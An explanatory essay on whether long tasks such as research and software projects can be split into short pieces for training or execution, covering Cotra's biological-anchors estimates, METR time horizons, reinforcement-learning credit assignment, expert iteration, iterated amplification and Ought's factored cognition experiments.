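# Whether Hard Tasks Can Be Split into Short Ones, and What This Means for Forecasts of Transformative AI

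## What it means to split a task into short pieces

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating research and development. Forecasts of when it will arrive depend heavily on the length of the tasks it must learn. Developers can train AI cheaply on tasks that take seconds or minutes and give quick feedback, but a scientific paper takes months to produce. If that work can be split into short tasks, AI that is good at short tasks may be enough to do it, and transformative AI may be close. If some of the work can't be split, developers may have to train AI on whole papers or whole research programmes, which would cost far more.

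The question entered AI forecasting through Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report she wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer) it would take to train a transformative model. Her biggest source of uncertainty was how long a model must work before training gets a usable signal. She found every value from one second to several years plausible, and her median estimate ranged from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP depending on the value.

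Holden Karnofsky illustrated this with essay writing in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary of the report for lay readers. A developer could give a model a million tries at writing an essay from start to finish, but it would be much cheaper to give it a million tries at reading a half-finished essay and adding one good sentence. A model that learned to do this could write a whole essay by repeating the step, without ever having been trained on whole essays. Decomposition means splitting a task into sub-tasks, such as adding one sentence, that can be trained on or carried out separately and then combined. Karnofsky thought it was crucial to the forecast whether the hardest and most important tasks can be decomposed like this.

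### Splitting for training, at run time and among people

Splitting for training means cutting the practice material into short episodes, each with its own feedback. Examples include Karnofsky's sentences and the customer-service calls Cotra used. A call lasts a few minutes, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. In 2020 Cotra thought it likely that networks trained on short tasks could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable work.

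Models can also learn some tasks with a training horizon shorter than the task itself. A game of DOTA, a team battle game, lasts about twenty minutes, but OpenAI's bot learned to play it well with a horizon of about two minutes. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcomes of its own attempts. According to Cotra, the bot's fast combat was strong enough to make up for its mediocre strategy over the whole game. So the short horizon weakened its play, but not enough to stop it from beating people.

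Splitting at run time happens after training, when many copies of the model, or many sessions of one copy, each do a piece of the task. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes, and starts and coordinates further copies. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes the same arrangement with people in place of copies. A human worker H has fifteen minutes for a short task, and an algorithm f(x, n) must solve a large task x, such as writing a paper that substantially advances its field, with at most n calls to H.

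Division of labour among people is the most familiar kind of splitting, but probably the least reliable guide to what AI can do. A firm that divides a project among ten engineers gives each of them a narrower job, but not necessarily a short one. An engineer may keep the same piece for a year, remember why last spring's design failed, and ask a colleague about the rest. Much of the gain is in calendar time, so a project's solo time (how long it takes one person working alone) differs from its team time (how long a well-staffed team needs by the calendar). METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that most of the months-long tasks people do require collaboration. A forecaster can infer little from this about whether a worker with no memory of last week could take over one of the pieces.

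A task can split well for training but badly at run time, or the reverse. A detective novel splits well for training, since a model can practise predicting the next sentence in thousands of existing novels. It splits badly at run time because the clue in chapter two has to fit the confession in chapter twenty. If twenty copies of the model each write a chapter at the same time, they will plant clues that lead nowhere. An orchard splits well at run time, since ten people can plant one in a day by taking a row each, and they barely need to talk. But it splits badly for training, because years pass before anybody knows whether they chose the right variety and spacing, so a short episode can't provide the feedback needed to learn.

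In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) split software work into separate sessions but kept each training task whole. They had models rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that the models could run but not read. An analyst session explores the original and writes down how it behaves. An implementer session, which cannot touch the original, writes code from those notes. A review session then compares the two programs and lists the differences for the next round. The sessions share files but cannot see each other's conversations. This workflow raised the share of tests that the model Qwen3.8-27B passed from 34.87% to 55.71%. For training, they built 1,648 environments, each a whole program with its own test suite. Fine-tuning on attempts at these raised the score to 42.84% without the workflow. Combining the two gave 56.25%, hardly more than the workflow alone. Some of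 the workflow's gain may not come from splitting the work, since the workflow also checks that each version compiles and restores the last working one if it doesn't.

### Three lengths for one program

Arguments about splitting tasks use three different measures of length, which can give very different results for the same project. We can compare them on gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. It is one of the programs in *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR. The AI has to rewrite the program without seeing its source code, and the new version must give exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of them hidden. This makes it an easily checked task, meaning one whose result people can test cheaply and quickly.

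**Time horizon** is the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Epoch AI believes the gotree task would take an engineer without AI help 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251, failing one test out of 2,001. Time horizon counts only the human's hours, so the model's 14 hours don't affect it. One success also doesn't show that the model has a time horizon of weeks, because it would have to complete about half of a varied set of tasks that long. The model may also have remembered parts of gotree's published code. Epoch AI doubts that memory dominated its results but cannot rule out that it helped.

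**Decomposed time horizon** is the shortest time T for which a relay of people, each working for only T before a newcomer takes over, could match the AI on the task. On gotree, a newcomer could pick one failing test, run the original to see the right output, write the missing code, check that nothing else broke, and leave. But a new worker, human or AI, must first spend time learning the state of the project, and each hand-over may lose some knowledge. With thousands of lines of unfamiliar code, a newcomer would spend most of an hour's stint reading. A few days looks like enough, so a project of up to 17 weeks may have a decomposed length of days. The relay will use more total labour than a single engineer would, and the definition needs a limit on this, because with unlimited people T could become absurdly short. One proposal is a hundred times the normal labour.

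**Effective horizon length** applies only to training. It is how much experience a model must process before the training process can measure whether a change made the model better or worse, expressed in seconds of the model's working time at a human pace. Cotra counts the 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as about 3,000 years of reading, or a third of a second per token.

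For gotree, the horizon depends on how the developer sets up the training. A model that learns by predicting the next token of existing programs gets feedback about every third of a second. If the developer rewards it each time one more command passes its tests, feedback comes after about a fortieth of the project, or 2 to 17 hours of work. If only the finished program earns a reward, feedback takes the full 2 to 17 weeks, which at the top end is over two million seconds. One round of feedback may not be enough, either. Cotra's full definition, which AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes, lists several things that lengthen the horizon further, including noisy proxies for the real goal, luck in how actions turn out, and very rare but important situations.

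### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements of time horizons come from METR and are based on how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold gain. The researchers timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks, they estimated the length instead.

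AI models then tried each task about eight times. For every model Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = ½. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is ½. This task length, h, is the model's time horizon.

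Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than their horizon. If it is five times shorter for this model, the model would succeed at 80% of 24-minute tasks and, since the curve is symmetrical in the logarithm of time, 20% of ten-hour tasks. Actual success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The logarithmic scale is also a simplification, since Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

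METR does not count work as one long task if it can be trivially split. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could hand the problems out to a thousand people. Rewriting gotree still counts as one long task under this rule, even though a relay could probably do it.

Task lengths are also based on how long the work takes someone new to the project. On a small set of issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Some of a task's measured length is therefore hand-over time, the hours a person spends getting to know the project.

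The method is now weakest on long tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, but by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks, with estimates of how long they would take humans, and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

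### What makes a task hard to split

The most obvious obstacle to splitting a task is dependence between its parts. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Even gotree has some of this dependence, because, as Epoch AI points out, a full rewrite requires devising a structure for the entire program. If the first worker in a relay chooses a bad structure, every later worker will have to deal with it. Dependence does the most damage at run time and may do little in training, where each fix can still have a quick test.

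Late feedback has the opposite effect. It can make short training episodes useless even when the task can still be split at run time, as in the orchard. Unclear goals hinder both kinds of splitting, because if nobody can say what a good result looks like, trainers and managers have no standard for checking the pieces. Much research has unclear goals and calls for research judgement, often called taste, which is skill at choosing questions, experiments and interpretations when no quick test can show which choice is right. METR's November update included such work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. That is one task with a small group of judges, but it is about as far as METR's tasks get from work that a test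 suite can check.

Splitting a task also requires identifying the pieces. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that people manage long projects by using memory, organisation and planning to treat them as sets of smaller subgoals. An AI that could do every sub-task of a project might still fail at the whole because it did not know what the sub-tasks were. But planning itself consists mostly of short decisions, and an AI that learned to make them well might need little further training to go from month-long projects to year-long ones.

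The hardest tasks to split are those that depend on an insight none of the parts contains. When Cotra returned to this in 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she thought that human work seems to get easier to split as it gets longer, and that most large software projects might be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". Her candidate for a real year-long task was a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough. A colleague could take over the notes, but nobody would know which of them mattered until the breakthrough.

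## How the length of training tasks sets the cost of training

Cotra's 2020 cost estimates for most of her scenarios come from one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. K·P^α is the number of samples of experience the network needs. H is the effective horizon length, which sets how many seconds each sample lasts, and F is the number of FLOP the model performs in each of those seconds. Cotra based K and α on theory and on earlier training runs. With α at 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many samples. H has no exponent, so training with a horizon ten times as long takes ten times as much compute.

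Cotra worked through the example of a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need hours to get good at one, so she set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and F = 10¹¹. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, it needs 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 samples, or about 65 billion hours of play. Each hour takes 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Her text gives the number of parameters as 10¹¹, but her total follows from 3 billion.) At her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the training would cost $200 million, and she wasn't surprised that nobody had paid that much for a model that learns games. If one-second samples were enough, training the same model would cost about $65,000.

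For a transformative model, she centred F on 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and P on 3 × 10¹⁴. She was much less sure about H, so she divided its possible values into three ranges and treated every order of magnitude within a range as equally likely.

| Range | Horizon | Median horizon | Median training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP |
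| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP |

(Cotra gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but for the median to be one year, the lower end must be a million seconds, or about 12 days.) GPT-3, the most advanced model when she wrote, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Even the short-horizon median is a hundred million times that, and the long-horizon median is ten million times the short-horizon median.

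### Why training might need long tasks

Neural networks need much more experience than people to learn. Professional players of StarCraft or DOTA usually train for a few years, but DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 years of StarCraft at a human pace, and OpenAI's DOTA bot needed 7,000 years of DOTA. The standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, makes the same kind of small adjustment after every piece of experience, while a person can work out what went wrong and change only that.

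Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn roughly as efficiently as people do, because it would need to take over unfamiliar jobs or do research on questions its training data did not cover. Gradient descent had not become dramatically more efficient in decades, and she doubted researchers could write a much better algorithm by hand. So she expected them to need meta-learning, which means training a model on many learning problems until it develops its own, better way of learning.

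Meta-learning needs long samples because each one is a whole episode of learning. To find out whether a change makes a model better at learning organic chemistry, the trainer has to let it study organic chemistry for a while and then test it. Cotra based her estimate of the samples' length on evolution, which selected animals for quick learning over hundreds of millions of generations. A generation lasted several months or years on average, so she used months to years as a naive starting value for H. She meant only that the samples might be about as long as a generation, not that training would take as much computation as evolution did.

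Evolution also suggests that long samples could be few. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so evolution may not have had to learn much over whole lifetimes. Cotra considered this but was sceptical. If the number of samples depended on genome size rather than brain size, her video-game learner would have cost only two or three million dollars, and somebody would probably have built one by 2020.

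### Ways to shorten the horizon

Cotra also listed several ways researchers might train models with short horizons. One is to reward behaviour before its consequences arrive. Adults praise a child for doing homework whose benefits are years away, and the child only has to care about the praise. Human overseers can reward a model in the same way, or the model can imitate experts who already know what works. Both methods require somebody to know which behaviour will have good results later, so they help more with routine engineering than with choosing a research question.

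Some skills may also carry over from short tasks to long ones without extra training. A model trained on arithmetic with numbers of many sizes will probably learn the actual rules, and then it can handle numbers larger than any it has seen. Cotra also thought models might build long chains of reasoning from short steps.

Even when a model has to train on long tasks, it may not need many of them. Cotra imagined a robot that earns a reward only by moving left for 10,000 steps. The robot needs a huge number of short samples to learn to control its legs, but it can learn the simple rule "keep going left" from a few long ones. If one sample in a thousand lasts 10,000 steps and the rest last one step, the average sample lasts only about 11 steps.

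Some valuable work already comes in short episodes. A venture capitalist studies a company, decides whether to invest, and moves on to the next. The investment may take years to pay off, but a model trained to do this work would not have to run during those years. If developers can simulate the outcome cheaply, most of the training cost comes from the model's working time. For the orchard in the previous section, this would require a good simulator of trees.

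Cotra expected all this to require a lot of infrastructure and know-how. She found a horizon of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

### Mixing short and long tasks

Any realistic training run would include tasks of many lengths, so Cotra built a simple model of the average. It has ten levels, from 1 second to 10⁹ seconds (32 years), each ten times as long as the one before. A share q of the training data goes to the one-second level, a share q of what remains goes to the ten-second level, and so on. The last level gets whatever is left:

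H = Σ q(1 − q)ⁿ · 10ⁿ (for n = 0 to 8) + (1 − q)⁹ · 10⁹

If q is 0.2, the last level gets 13% of the data and the average horizon is 4.4 years. If q is 0.8, the last level gets only one sample in two million and the average is 15 minutes, but those samples still account for more than half of the average. If q is 0.9, the average is nine seconds, because the data shrink tenfold at each level, which cancels the tenfold increase in length.

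A high q means that a model can learn most of what long tasks require from short practice, so it needs few long samples. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the cost of training by a factor of about 150,000. Nobody in 2020 had a good way to measure q, and Cotra had heard more extreme views on both sides. Some people thought predicting the next word would teach a model nearly everything, with a little fine-tuning at the end. Others thought 1% or 10% of the data would have to come from very long tasks, which would then account for most of the cost. She started out closer to the second group and ended up very uncertain.

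### How the estimates have fared

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, partly because short-horizon training now seemed more likely to be enough. She had changed her view of what the first transformative models would have to do, though she had not seen much evidence that meta-learning was needing less compute. She thought that coding models working close to their training data might be able to automate most of AI research, and models that did so could help to build efficient learners later.

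Another revision raised α from 0.8 to about 1. As *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* explains, the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that the amount of training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with a hundred times as many parameters then needs a hundred times as much data instead of about forty times as much. Because Cotra had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, this change increased her estimate of the cost of training.

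Developers are still well short of even her short-horizon median. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at her report, the computation available for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year. Six years of that growth from GPT-3 gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a 2026 model, though this is an extrapolation, not a figure any company has disclosed. Better algorithms have made each FLOP about three times as effective every year, so matching that run with 2020 methods would take roughly 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is about 70 times less than the short-horizon median and 200,000 times less than the medium-horizon one.

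Models trained on this kind of budget can already do some very long tasks, such as rewriting gotree, which would take an engineer weeks. Yet most of their training was on very short tasks. In 2025, AI Futures Project guessed that about 90% of training was next-token prediction, 9% was simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% was everything else. This fits a high q much better than a low one, at least for software.

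It is less clear how far this extends beyond easily checked work. A 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about four. One comment on the post attributes the success on the longest tasks mainly to how easily they split, and only partly to developers being able to train on them. If so, we should expect less from the same models on work that a large team of newcomers could not divide among themselves.

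*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats METR's results as ruling out the short-horizon estimate, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and transformative AI has not arrived. This confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the samples it trained on. Cotra's short-horizon estimate was about a brain-sized model trained on short samples with around 10³¹ FLOP, and nobody has trained such a model. It is evidence for short horizons when models learn mostly from short samples and then complete tasks that take hours or weeks.

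### What one reward at the end of a task teaches

Since about 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, including on tasks that take a model a long time, although long episodes are an expensive way to train a model. METR has suggested that the greater use of reinforcement learning may be why time horizons started growing faster, and by January 2026 it estimated that they were growing about sixfold in nine months.

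In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how inefficient training becomes as tasks get longer. A model learning to predict text gets about 3 bits of information per token for most of training. A model practising a task that it can only pass or fail gets at most 1 bit, at the end of each attempt. Reasoning models of that time wrote more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so they received less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks of an hour or two, Ord guessed a million tokens per attempt, which would give about a million times less information per token than text prediction. An attempt yields a full bit on average only if the model succeeds half the time; at a 1% success rate, it yields about 0.08 bits.

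These figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, so it may learn less. A bit about whether a program works is also more useful than a bit about how somebody phrased a comment online. Developers can provide more bits by giving partial credit, as when each command in a program like gotree has its own tests. Ord guessed that reinforcement learning would still make models very good at the tasks they practise, but would improve them less at everything else than scaling up text prediction had.

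A pass or fail also doesn't show which of the model's decisions were good. If an agent takes 200 steps and fails because of step 40, simple methods discourage all 200 alike. Several groups worked on this credit-assignment problem in 2026. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates how much each step contributed once the outcome is known. *TRCA* (2026) uses a rubric to reward individual steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for individual steps, and sets the mix for each step by the probability the model assigned to its own response. This method had the highest average success rates of those compared in the paper, with almost no extra computation. The tests used small models doing household chores in a text world and shopping on a simulated website,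 so the method may not work as well on a month of engineering.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also looked at how performance rises with spending. In OpenAI's published results, about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning gave the same gain as letting the model think 100 times longer. By the estimates he used, 1,000 times more thinking improves performance about as much as 100 times more pre-training, the usual increase from one GPT generation to the next. *How well does RL scale* concluded that matching that gain would take roughly a million times more reinforcement learning. Ord expected such increases to become impractical soon, after some easy gains from a very low starting point.

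Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data behind this are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. Progress since then doesn't seem to have slowed either. The Redwood Research post says that its author had expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, but now expects it to be clearly faster.

### How cost grows with length

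Cotra's formula assumes that training cost rises in proportion to the horizon. Hilton, Tang and Schulman tested this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). They trained a model to identify handwritten digits one after another, and varied the number of later steps, from 1 to 256, that the algorithm counted when judging each answer. The later digits were unrelated to the answer, so counting them only added noise. The number of samples the model needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon.

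Suppose a task needs a million samples plus 10,000 for each step of horizon. A horizon of 100 steps then takes 2 million samples, about twice as many as a horizon of one step. A horizon of 10,000 steps takes 101 million, and beyond that the number of samples grows almost in proportion to the horizon. Moderately long tasks therefore need less training than Cotra's formula suggests. But the model in this experiment got a reward at every step and never had to discover a long sequence of correct actions. Rarer rewards could increase the number of samples needed, as a comment under *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* points out.

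In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked primary-school maths problems into chains, so that each problem used the answer to the previous one, and rewarded the model only for the final answer. If a model gets each problem right half the time, it completes a chain of ten about once in a thousand attempts and a chain of twenty about once in a million. The model then learns nothing from nearly all its attempts, because they earn no reward. In their simplified mathematical model, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

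They avoided this by starting with single problems and lengthening the chains once the model had mastered the shorter ones. Most attempts at the next length then reach the new link. In the same mathematical model, the number of attempts needed for each update then grows only in proportion to the chain's length. Rewarding every correct link has the same effect, but it requires someone to check each link, while gradually lengthening the chains requires checking only the final answer.

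### Whether practice on short tasks carries over

The same experiment tested whether a model can learn long tasks by practising short ones. Motwani and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, in different ways and measured how often each solved chains of one to five problems:

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
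| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths in random order | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems hardly helped with long chains, and training on only the longest chains made the model worse at them. Motwani and colleagues think that long chains require skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results, that single problems never exercise. The order of training also mattered, since the random mix did worst of all even though it contained every length and used as much computation as the other two failed methods. Cotra's mixture model leaves out order because it includes only the amount of data at each length. These results come from a small model, though, and even its best version failed nine out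 of ten chains of five problems.

In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) got much better transfer from short tasks to long ones by training a model together with its scaffold. The scaffold stores a long text outside the model, and the model writes code to split the text and pass the pieces to fresh copies of itself. The researchers trained this system on six kinds of short task and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In one, it trained on finding two items in up to 64,000 tokens and was tested on finding eight in 2 to 4 million. Its scores on the long versions rose roughly in step with its scores on the short ones. The same model without the scaffold often did better in training, but much less of that improvement carried over to the long versions.

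The scaffold helps because each copy reads only a short piece of a familiar kind, and the top-level model can reuse the same plan with more pieces. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that could write code but could not call copies. It did well when a program could solve the whole task, such as tracing routes through a network, but struggled when the task required reading and understanding each piece.

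In these tests, a longer task mostly meant more text to process in the same way. In the maths chains, however, each problem depended on the last, and the model needed practice on longer chains. So practice on short tasks may prepare a model well for a large but repetitive project, but much less well for one where each result changes what to do next.

Training may not need many long tasks, though. When Motwani and colleagues used more short chains and fewer long ones, the model could still do about as well, but it needed more training computation. Training also improved its performance on quite different problems. Training only on chains of primary-school maths raised its score on AIME 2024, a hard competition for secondary-school students, from 5.1% to 10.5%. *KLong* (2026) similarly reports that an agent trained on extremely long tasks also got better at other coding tasks. If this holds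 for larger models, a modest number of long tasks could improve their work well beyond those tasks.

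## Building long reasoning out of short steps

A founder who has sold a company can usually explain the decision as a chain of short steps. For example, the offer was good because the company was worth less than that, and it was worth less because it would have needed far more users to justify the price. Cotra suggested training a model on single steps like these, chaining many of them into a slow, careful decision, and then training the model to reach that decision directly. The improved model can take bigger steps, so developers can repeat the process. If this works, a model could learn to do the equivalent of a year's thinking without training on any episode nearly that long.

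### Expert iteration

The idea has worked best in board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) taught a program to play Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal grid, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Their method, expert iteration, uses a slow "expert", a search program that simulates 10,000 continuations before each move. It also uses a fast "apprentice", a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead.

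The apprentice plays against itself to produce varied positions. The expert searches for the best move in each one, and a new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices. The expert then uses the new apprentice to decide which moves are worth exploring. This makes the expert stronger, and the cycle starts again.

After several batches of imitation, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, so it could do in one step roughly what had taken 10,000 simulations. When Anthony and colleagues used the apprentice to guide the search, the guided search beat the original in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%.

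DeepMind's AlphaZero used much the same cycle for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), starting from random play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. The finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network had learned which moves were worth examining.

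The method makes fast progress if the expert is much better than the apprentice and the next apprentice can come close to matching the expert. This is easier in games than in most work, because a program can simulate the consequences of any move exactly and every game ends in an undisputed result.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

A city choosing between two designs for a transit system has no such simulator. It could train a model to imitate human judgements, but those judgements may be poor, and the city would wait about ten years for data on how the system turned out. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a method for such questions in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Paul Christiano also calls it iterated distillation and amplification. The method replaces the search program with a person who divides up the question. The person might ask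 which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost leads to smaller ones, such as how much comparable projects cost to build.

If H is the person and X is the model, training works like this:

1. H takes a question and puts several sub-questions to copies of X. After reading the replies, H writes an answer. This is amplification, because H and the copies should do better together than X does alone.
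2. A second model learns to imitate H's part of the work, so that H doesn't have to take part every time.
3. X learns to give the team's final answer directly, without asking any sub-questions. This is distillation.
4. The improved X answers the next sub-questions, and the process continues.

At first X's replies are useless, so H can only answer questions that need no help. X learns those answers, H uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those too.

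The work behind each answer can grow exponentially. Suppose H spends 15 minutes on each question and asks X ten sub-questions. Once X can match H working alone, the team's answer represents 11 stints of 15 minutes, one for H and one for each reply. Once X can match that team, the next answer represents 111 stints, and two more rounds bring the total to 11,111. That is about 2,800 hours, well over a working year, although H never spent more than 15 minutes on a question. This assumes that X copies each team perfectly and that short stints can replace a year of continuous work.

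Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems. In one, the model saw a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to say where an item would be after up to 63 shuffles. To find an item's place after 40 shuffles, H can ask where it is after 20, then ask where an item starting from that place would be after another 20. In these experiments H was a hand-written program instead of a person. It had to give 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The model learned all five problems, at worst somewhat more slowly than with ordinary training, and used about twice as much computation per question. But the splits were known to be correct, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether people can split real problems.

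The method can work even if teamwork is inefficient. If ten copies of X do 10% better than one, X can still learn from them, and the copies can work one after another. But the training questions must cover every kind of sub-question that might arise, which is hard to ensure for open-ended research. X is also always a little less accurate than the team it imitates, and its errors can carry over into later answers.

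If AlphaZero learns a bad way of playing, the results of its games eventually reveal it. Iterated amplification has no outside result to learn from, so if H combines the answers badly, X learns to do the same. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which H and the copies also inspect the model during training. This may catch some problems, but H and the copies may overlook the same ones the model does.

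### Factored cognition

Iterated amplification relies on the factored cognition hypothesis that many workers can do hard thinking together even if each sees only a small part of the problem. Each worker should be able to solve a sub-task without knowing the whole task.

One of the examples in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) is to estimate the number of cells in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog. The top worker asks for the volume of the frog and the volume of one cell, and divides the first by the second. We can add another level with rough numbers:

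- **Volume of the frog:** one worker asks for its length and width, gets 8 mm and 3 mm, and treats it as a cylinder. The volume is π × 1.5² × 8, or about 57 mm³.
- **Volume of a cell:** another worker asks for the width of a typical cell, gets 0.015 mm, and treats it as a sphere. The volume is about 0.0000018 mm³.
- **Number of cells:** the top worker divides 57 by 0.0000018 and gets about 32 million.

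The person who looks up the width of a cell doesn't need to know that anybody is counting cells, but this can cause errors. A frog's egg is a single cell, and if that person looks up an egg 1 mm wide, the estimate for the whole frog is about a hundred cells. The top worker would probably notice that error. But if half the frog's volume is fluid and bone, the estimate is about twice what it should be, and no worker has the job of checking for this.

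### What happened when people tried it

In late 2018 Ought organised a relay for programmers. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a collection of puzzles that require both mathematics and code, then passed the notes and code to a new player. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four.

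That is an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, but the work was spread unevenly, and 15 puzzles had chains of five people or fewer. One puzzle was still unsolved after 41 players, probably in part because nobody found a one-line bug. Ought didn't carefully compare the relay with people working alone. The relay was probably less efficient, but the players had little practice at working this way, and practised players might have done better.

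Ought also had people answer questions by splitting them into trees of smaller questions, but found that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree. In 2019 it switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers. A judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, which was less than the full review. Two experts who had read the whole review offered different answers, and one was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave competing answers to each question, and another judge chose between them in the same way.

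These trees grew too large as well. One ran for over two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and did not reach an answer. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies for themselves, but many of the strategies they found suited only this game.

Ought (2020) then ran a simpler test with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert made a claim about a review and supported it with sub-claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

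| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

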